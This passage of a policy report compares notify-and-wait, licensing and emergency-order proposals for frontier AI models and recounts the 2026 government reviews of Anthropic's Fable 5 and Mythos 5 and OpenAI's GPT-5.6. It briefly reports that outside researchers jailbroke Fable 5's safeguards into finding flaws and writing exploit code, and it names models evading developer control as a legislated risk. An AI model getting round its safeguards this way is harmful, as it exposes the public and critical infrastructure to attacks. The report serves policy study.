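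With an administrative order, the regulator itself would decide whether a model fails the test. The FTC long worked partly this way. According to Collins, it sought a preliminary injunction in federal court and a permanent ban in its own administrative trial, but it now seeks both in court. The regulator's specialists could decide faster than a judge new to the subject. But the regulator would both investigate and judge, and the developer would have to sue to overturn the result. Appeals courts generally accept an agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, so the developer would start at a disadvantage. The law could reduce this disadvantage by separating investigators from decision-makers and requiring a court to rule within, say, 15 working days.

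For hosted models, the duty of care is probably enough if an emergency order is also available, since a mistaken release can be partly reversed. The case for an administrative order is stronger for published weights, because a court ruling that comes a week too late can achieve almost nothing.

### Carpenter's analysis of approval

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examines the strictest option, approval regulation, in a preliminary draft titled *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By his definition, the regulator makes a company run experiments on a product before selling it, and then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. A drug company, for instance, tests a molecule on animals and then on people in successive trials, and submits the results to the FDA, which can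 refuse approval.

The threat of refusal gives companies a reason to test more. It also gives them a reason to behave well, because their profits depend on getting the next product approved. Carpenter points out that most of the cost comes from the experiments, not from the agency's decision. Testing doesn't require a veto, so a notify-and-wait rule could make developers run specified danger tests before filing while leaving the regulator to prove its case. Developers would avoid an indefinite queue but would still pay for the tests.

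Carpenter doubts that the drug model would transfer easily to AI. A drug is a fixed molecule with a known sponsor, and outsiders can usually see that trials are taking place. A developer can train an AI model in private, and others can cheaply adapt it into many versions, each of which might count as a new product. He considers enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles. Enforcement would be easier if only a few companies could build the most advanced models, which may be true for now. According to Stan, Reuters named only three US companies, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, with the kind of model the Senate draft would cover.

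The other major obstacle is measuring harm. Doctors know how to recognise liver damage and count it. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular injury, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about one in 1,000. Carpenter uses a standard insurance model to explain what a similar estimate for AI would require. The total harm by time *t* is *X*(*t*) = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*<sub>*N*(*t*)</sub>, where *N*(*t*) is the number of harmful events by then and each *Y* is the harm from one event. An insurer needs to know how often events happen and how much the harm varies between them. For AI catastrophes, nobody has a record of either, and there may be possible events that nobody has thought of.

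Carpenter suggests writing detailed scenarios of harms that have not yet happened, as armed forces do in war games, but warns that imagining the end of the world should not automatically justify the strictest rule. Testers might not need a large sample, since they can attack a model deliberately, as bank regulators test a bank against an imagined crisis. But Carpenter says he knows of no financial regulator that requires such a test before a company can release a product.

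The measurement problem affects all four powers, not only approval. A judge applying a duty of care, for example, would lack the same data. The powers differ in who bears the consequences of the uncertainty. Under approval, a developer that can't prove its model safe must keep it off the market, even if the model is harmless. Under a notify-and-wait rule, a regulator that can't prove the danger must let the release go ahead, and the public bears the risk. Someone who thinks a catastrophe fairly likely will therefore prefer approval, while someone who thinks most models harmless will prefer the lighter rule.

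Conditions attached to a release would also need enforcement. Carpenter cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31%) to do further studies. An AI regulator that settled for a promise of later testing could expect similar trouble unless clearance lapsed when the developer missed the deadline.

Carpenter does not reject approval altogether, but he proposes starting with something lighter, such as registration, and learning from it. Drug law developed in roughly that order. The 1906 law let the federal government remove drugs from sale but not block them beforehand. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 more than 100 people died after taking a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The company had tested the medicine only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The next year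 Congress gave the FDA 60 days to stop a new drug, which could go on sale if the agency did not object. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days, required proof that drugs work, and barred sales of a new drug until the FDA approved it.

Opponents of licensing can reasonably see a warning in this history, since a notify-and-wait rule turned into an approval rule within 25 years. Carpenter finds no general law that regulation only tightens. For many cancer drugs, for example, the FDA now accepts early signs such as tumour shrinkage instead of waiting for evidence of longer survival. He also expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules for some time, because fewer professions and institutions have developed around them.

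### The free-speech objection

Unlike merging companies, a developer that wants to publish weights could object that a ban on publication restrains speech. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that stop a publication before it appears. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment also protects encryption source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

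Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech, because nobody can read billions of numbers for their ideas and most people download them to run the model. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A ban based on a model's ability to break into computer networks would resemble that order, but one based on its political opinions would not, so the legal test should exclude harms that come from persuading people.

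Biological danger is harder to classify, because the model may do harm by explaining something. The nearest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. One trial judge's order is weak support for a general power, but it suggests that a risk of mass death can outweigh the legal protection given to ordinary writing.

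The procedure would matter as much as the reason for a ban. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films. It held that a censor must, within a short fixed period, either allow a film or go to court and bear the burden of proof there, and that the court must decide promptly. The HSR process is similar, so a notify-and-wait rule enforced in court would be easier to defend than an approval requirement. An administrative order would also be harder to defend, because the publisher would have to sue. The constitutional objection is strongest for published weights, which also present the strongest safety case for giving the regulator more power.

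Even a notify-and-wait rule could be too slow. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed customs officials 14 days to go to court over seized pictures and required a decision within 60 days. If model weights received the same protection as pictures, a 90-day wait for every publication would be hard to justify. Congress could let a developer demand an early decision once its filing was complete, and the regulator would then have 14 days to sue or let the developer publish.

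## Notice and waiting rules in AI laws, bills and company plans

By early December 2026, lawmakers and AI companies had proposed most parts of a notify-and-wait rule for frontier models, but none of the main texts combined them. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require notice or published reports but no waiting period. Senator Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would add a short wait but give the government no power to block a release. Other bills would grant that power, and one would require approval before release.

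The table includes the HSR Act for reference, but the comparison is this report's own. Neither the access rule in Warner's bill nor the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, cites merger law as a model.

| Text | Trigger | Length of wait | Effect of silence | Power to extend | Power to block | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
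| HSR Act | Merger above a dollar threshold | Usually 30 days | The merger may go ahead | Second request | Only through a court | Notify-and-wait |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations, reached or expected | None | None | Not applicable | The Commission can demand restriction or withdrawal | Reporting-only, with strong later powers |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly release of a new frontier model | None | None | Not applicable | None | Reporting-only |
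| Warner's bill | Release of a model with dangerous abilities | 21 days | The developer may release | None | None | Notify-and-wait |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Release of a new or substantially modified model above 10^26 operations | None | None | Emergency orders are renewable | Emergency orders of 45 and then 90 days | Reporting-only, with an emergency power |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal use or release | Time for government testing | Release apparently allowed unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it | Emergency orders can halt a model | Yes | Between notify-and-wait and licensing |
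| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Until approval | The model stays off the market | Not needed | Refusal of approval | Licensing |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release of a frontier model | Until an evaluation deadline | The developer may release | None, if the deadline is firm | None | Notify-and-wait |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | An evaluator's finding of imminent danger | None | None | Not applicable | Yes, in the draft bill through a judge | Reporting-only, with a power to block |

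### Laws that require notice but no wait

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the Act's test for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that the model will meet it. The Act presumes that a model meets the test once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. The two weeks are a filing deadline, and the article does not require the developer to pause training or delay a release while the Commission reads the notice.

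The training run described earlier, 10^26 operations over 116 days, would pass the EU threshold on about day 12. A developer that had not foreseen this would have to file by day 26, with 90 days of training left. Developers plan their compute in advance, so most should be able to file earlier, perhaps before training starts.

The Commission's main powers come later. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model, demand that the developer reduce a serious risk, have the model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers resemble the antitrust agencies' power to challenge a merger after it closes, except that the Commission can act without going to court first, and a developer that objects must contest the decision there.

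The state laws are lighter. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that California, New York and Illinois have all built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when releasing it, so state officials may first read about a model when customers are already using it. The law also requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

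The text that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill after agreeing amendments that removed this ban, which was roughly equivalent to section 7 of the Clayton Act. With the ban, New York would have had a legal test for dangerous models but no waiting period in which to apply it, much like US merger law before 1976.

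In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The FRONTIER Act already borrows California's rule that a report may come out "before, or concurrently with" the release.

### Warner's 21-day wait

Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026 comes closest to the HSR design. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before offering the model in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill has been introduced but has no cosponsors, according to PRIA's tracking page.

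Its trigger is much vaguer than the HSR Act's. The rule covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop a process for deciding which abilities count. But the bill gives the board up to 120 days to hold its first meeting and doesn't delay the start of the access rule. For the first few months, each developer might therefore have to decide for itself whether its model qualified, whereas merging companies can look up a dollar figure. The words "could be modified" also widen the rule, because further training can add abilities the original model lacked.

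An HSR filing consists of documents that help officials decide whether to look further. Warner's access rule would instead have developers give the NSA access to the model itself, and it does not require their test results, a description of their safeguards or the reports their managers received. NSA staff would have to find any dangers themselves in three weeks. The wording also does not specify whether they would work on the developer's computers or receive a copy of the weights.

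After the 21 days, the developer may release the model without the NSA's approval, provided it has also entered the model in a public registry run by NIST. The NSA must share relevant guidance based on its tests, but the developer does not have to follow it. If NSA staff found on day 20 that the model could break into power companies' networks, they would have to advise the developer and could try to warn the companies. They would have no equivalent of a second request, and the access rule gives no one the power to ask a judge to stop the release.

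The penalty clause makes this less clear. It sets a daily fine for violating the access rule, and the fine runs while the model is available without the NSA's supposedly voluntary guidance. On the most natural reading, a developer that gave access on time owes nothing, even if it never received guidance. But a developer that broke the rule might have to keep paying until the NSA supplied the guidance, and the bill sets no deadline for that. If a court read the clause more broadly and required every developer to obtain guidance, the rule would become a licensing requirement. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the fine 21 days after the developer gives the NSA access.

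The fine would be at least $100,000 a day, nearly twice the HSR maximum. But the Attorney General would first have to send the developer a notice, and the developer could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days. If a model earned $1 million a day and the notice arrived two weeks after an unlawful launch, the developer could collect $21 million, meet both conditions on the last permitted day and pay no fine.

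The access rule also lacks several smaller parts of the HSR procedure. It has no early termination, so the developer of a plainly harmless model would have to wait the full 21 days. It does not specify when a change to a model starts a new waiting period, and it makes no exception for urgent security fixes. It also applies only to models offered in commerce, so a developer could use a model internally on the day training ended.

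### What a wait can do without a power to block

The waiting period in Warner's bill serves a different purpose from the one in merger law. The bill would open a secure NSA test facility to companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and to the firms that maintain their software. They could test a new model against their own systems before its public release. If an electricity company found that the model could exploit a flaw in its control software, it could start fixing the flaw before attackers had access to the model.

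This would help defenders even though Congress had written no legal test for a dangerous model, but mostly against cyberattacks. A hospital cannot prepare for an unknown pathogen in three weeks, and replacing industrial equipment can take far longer than changing a line of code. If a repair took 60 days, the bill would give the NSA no way to get that much time.

The wait might delay developers very little. Because the access rule requires no test results, a developer could start the 21 days as soon as it had a final version. In the calendar used earlier, both developers finalise their models on 1 March 2027. If they gave access that day, they could release from 22 March, which is the faster developer's planned launch date and more than three weeks before the slower one's. But if the tests led to changes, both would need to know whether the changed model counted as a new one.

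Warner, with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, also proposed a longer wait. Their bill, which the Senate blocked on 29 September 2026, would have given the government access 45 days before release. A developer that gave access on 1 March could have launched on 15 April, so the slower developer would again have lost no time and the faster one would have launched 24 days late.

### FRONTIER's emergency orders

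The FRONTIER Act does almost the opposite. It would let the government stop a dangerous model but would not make developers wait before releasing one. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that the earlier draft also covered subjects such as workforce policy and AI literacy. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the narrower July bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers.

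The main visibility rule in Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is reporting-only. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model before or at release, and also after a "substantial modification", which includes publishing the model's weights or letting customers train it further. This partly provides the rule on updates that Warner's bill lacks.

If the Commerce Secretary preliminarily determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, so the two orders together could keep a model off the market for 135 days. Renewing the final order would require a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington, according to the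 Office of Rep. Trahan. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $10 million a day for each violation, about 188 times the HSR maximum.

The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk avoids one problem with emergency powers by requiring the risk, but not the harm, to be close at hand. The risk must be "present or impending", and it is catastrophic if it is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might therefore qualify even if the government knew of no plot. The bill does not define how large a risk must be to count as "material", so a judge would probably have to decide that in the first case.

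It also partly settles what a model should be compared with. Information does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained general-purpose AI). A developer therefore could not easily defend its model by showing that rivals' models explain the same technique. The weapons clause leaves some room for that defence, because it covers only help that is "not publicly available" and does not expressly rule out other models as public sources.

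An order can stop a release only if the Secretary learns about the danger before the release. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body with access to their records. This organisation would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary after concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers below that tier would not have one. If one of these developers published a new model's weights and its report on the same morning, thousands of people might already have copies of the model by the time the Secretary issued an order.

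FRONTIER's compute threshold of 10^26 operations could also become less useful over time. The July text would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not cover smaller models that better methods had made equally dangerous.

The July text would also have overridden state laws on the same subjects. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan's November revision would not override stronger state laws. They call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main proposals, with a power to block dangerous models but no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says the two are still talking. According to Stan, the Senate negotiators' September draft, which combines a duty of care with a power to block, would override state laws.

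### Government testing and a licence

The SAFE AI Act discussion draft of 2 December 2026, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), states could adopt stronger protections.

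SAFE is hard to classify. The Secretary's power to block a model suggests that it may be released if the Secretary does nothing, which would make the draft a strong notify-and-wait rule. But if developers had to wait for evaluators to finish and the evaluators had no deadline, a shortage of evaluators would keep models off the market, as a licensing backlog would. The final text could settle this with one sentence stating what happens when a fixed testing period ends without a decision.

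The evaluators would be on site, so they might notice internal use that outsiders would miss. A merger-style filing cannot solve that problem. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. Neither power has a counterpart in the HSR Act, which deals with one transaction at a time.

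SAFE's emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the length of tasks that the best models can complete would grow 32-fold in that period. Regulators need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. A simple duty to file and wait, with a form specified in the statute, could probably start much sooner.

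Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, is the only one of these bills that would clearly create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues report that developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and that the bill would in effect formalise the reviews the Trump administration was already conducting after a June 2026 executive order. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, which could spare the government much of the technical work. No model would be cleared by default, so one that nobody had checked for its ability to help design a weapon would stay off the market. Under Warner's bill, it could be released after three weeks.

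### What the companies have proposed

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, published in June 2026, contains the clearest example of clearance by silence. CAISI would have to evaluate a frontier model before its release, and the developer could not refuse. But if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a result. The developer would therefore know the longest possible delay in advance, as merging companies do during the first 30 days of an HSR review. The evaluation could not block the release, so the public would have no assurance that anyone could act on the result.

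The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal blueprint for depending on methods that do not yet exist, including ways to evaluate models and to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The blueprint would also need certified assessors. The institute expects all this to take years and fears that Congress could override state laws before the federal replacement works. A deadline for evaluations would have the same problem, because it could apply from the first day, when CAISI might have few good tests to run, and early models would go through by default.

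Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, also from June, would let the government block or reverse a model's release. The company later circulated a draft bill based on the framework. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms from a leaked copy that Politico obtained. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

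Under the draft, independent evaluators would examine developers and their models periodically. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. The evaluator would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to block the model (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). Antitrust agencies also have to persuade a judge to block a merger. But the draft has no waiting period tied to each release, so a developer could launch a model between assessments. The government would then be suing after the release, as the antitrust agencies did with mergers before 1976.

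The draft drew strong criticism. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Neely gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a test that courts could enforce, but warned that a regulated company tends to set a standard it can meet. He expects the outcome to depend on less prominent provisions, such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised to revise the draft.

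OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed a different half of the HSR design. OpenAI's proposal would set a deadline for review, after which the model could go ahead if the government had not responded. Anthropic's draft would let the government go to court. A law that combined them would give CAISI a fixed period to examine every new frontier model and let the Commerce Department sue before the period ended. The law would still need a way to extend the review. It would probably also need a broader legal test than Anthropic's three-item list, which would miss any catastrophe its drafters had not thought of.

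Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review of up to 30 days, the same length as the usual HSR wait. That wording leaves open whether a developer could release its model on day 31 without an answer. If so, the proposal would be a notify-and-wait rule, but if the developer still needed a favourable result, the 30 days would only be a target for a licensing office.

### Notice before training

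All the waiting periods in these bills and plans come after a developer has trained its model. Researchers have long suggested that governments should be told about large training runs earlier. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts on possible duties for the leading AI companies. One proposed duty, which did not include a waiting period, was to register large training runs with a government body before starting them.

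President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require companies to report training they had planned or begun above 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The order did not impose a waiting period, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, also covered the start of training, because its definition of a developer included anyone taking steps to begin a training run of a covered model.

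The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains a weak form of early notice. Large developers (those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years) would need a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department to develop a frontier model. The penalty for violations would be $10,000 a day. But the statement would cover only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact details, so officials would learn who was training frontier models but nothing about any particular run.

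That form would be easy to improve. A developer already filing it could attach the short pre-training notice described earlier and update the notice before each large run, without delaying any training.

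## Government review of new models before release in 2026

While Congress debated whether to require a waiting period, the Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme for examining new models before release. In the same month, the administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. These episodes are the best available evidence of how pre-release review works in the United States without a statute.

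### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to create a voluntary framework for access and a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A model that crosses a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision the director of the NSA makes after consulting other officials. Because only cyber abilities count, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

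Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

This period comes before a model's release to partners. Public release normally comes later, and the order sets no length for the partner phase. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the practical delay can therefore exceed 30 days. In the calendar used earlier, a developer that gave the government access on 16 March 2027 for the full period could release its model to partners on 15 April. If the partner phase lasted 13 days, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the public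 launch would come on 28 April. Many accounts get this period wrong. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described it as the 30 days before public release, and NDTV's *Trump signs order giving government access to AI models before release* left unclear which release it meant.

The HSR Act requires a 30-day wait, whereas the order sets 30 days as the maximum period of government access to a model. A developer may give the government a week of access or none. The end of the period has no legal effect because the developer may release the model at any time. The order is weaker than even a reporting-only rule, which at least requires developers to report.

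Companies still bargained hard over the length. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump planned to sign the draft on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump publicly said he cancelled because he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. The only other notable change BGR found in the signed version was a role for the Commerce Secretary in the consultations.

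The Record called the 90 days mandatory, but the draft wording that Lennett quotes also only allowed developers to provide access. Companies had reason to care about the length of a voluntary period because it could later become compulsory, and BGR says the signed order did not remove that fear. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues also warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that did not participate would face no penalty but might be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to other developers' models.

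The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some officials had earlier compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", and this clause rejects that idea. But the clause only limits how officials may read that section. It does not remove their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

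### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic and the White House had already disagreed in the spring about access to the company's first Mythos model. In April Anthropic shared the model with a limited group of organisations, warning that it was too good at finding security flaws for wide release. The company then planned to add about 70 more organisations. The White House objected on security grounds and because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports.

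On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

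Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around those safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials, according to media reports summarised in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At least five other companies contacted the government on 11 and 12 June, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

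Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it refused. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the company received a call at 1 p.m. on 12 June giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes a longer effort of about a day. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

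The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick set no end date, threatened civil and criminal penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

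Lutnick relied on two export control powers (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A 2018 statute lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, called the department's use of these powers novel. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department control remote use, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

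One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first. They also asked who would decide when to restore access, by what criteria and on what timeline. A statute modelled on the HSR Act would settle most of the procedural questions in advance.

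On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

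### Whether the danger justified it

The government had serious reasons to act quickly. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable ran on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Several large companies had raised concerns about it within a day, and officials also feared unauthorised Chinese access. If the bypass had been broad, attackers could have used it while the two sides argued.

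Sacks defended the action, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, and denied that it was connected to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government, which included a Pentagon decision in March to label the company a supply-chain risk. But people who spoke to Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) blamed personality clashes and the speed of the technology for the choice of "a blunt instrument" over a more precise measure.

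Later evidence mostly favours Anthropic. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, concluded that the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it to find and repair their own security flaws.

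This suggests that officials didn't need to keep Fable offline for as long as they did, though it doesn't prove they were wrong to worry on 12 June, when they had to act on what they knew. The government's tests may have shown something worse, but the government did not publish even the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

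### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI worked with the government from the start, and by late June it had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office then asked it to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict a model before launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but not that the government would approve each customer. About 20 companies received access on 26 June.

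The request cited no statute. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration also thought a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. That is a reasonable use of a delay even if the government cannot block the release, as with the 21-day wait in Warner's bill.

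In OpenAI's own tests, the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. CAISI then ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July, and it did.

Accounts of the arrangement differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first users as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds like notice. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first, which is approval. After the public launch date became known, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest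 entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

Critics say that such arrangements amount to unofficial licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, wrote of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" when Trump signed the order. The charge looks largely right for GPT-5.6. OpenAI could legally have refused, but the government had forced its main competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. In Anthropic's case, the Commerce Department openly imposed a licence requirement, though it is unclear whether the law allowed it to do so.

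### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the final version with invited companies, including Nvidia. The government had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

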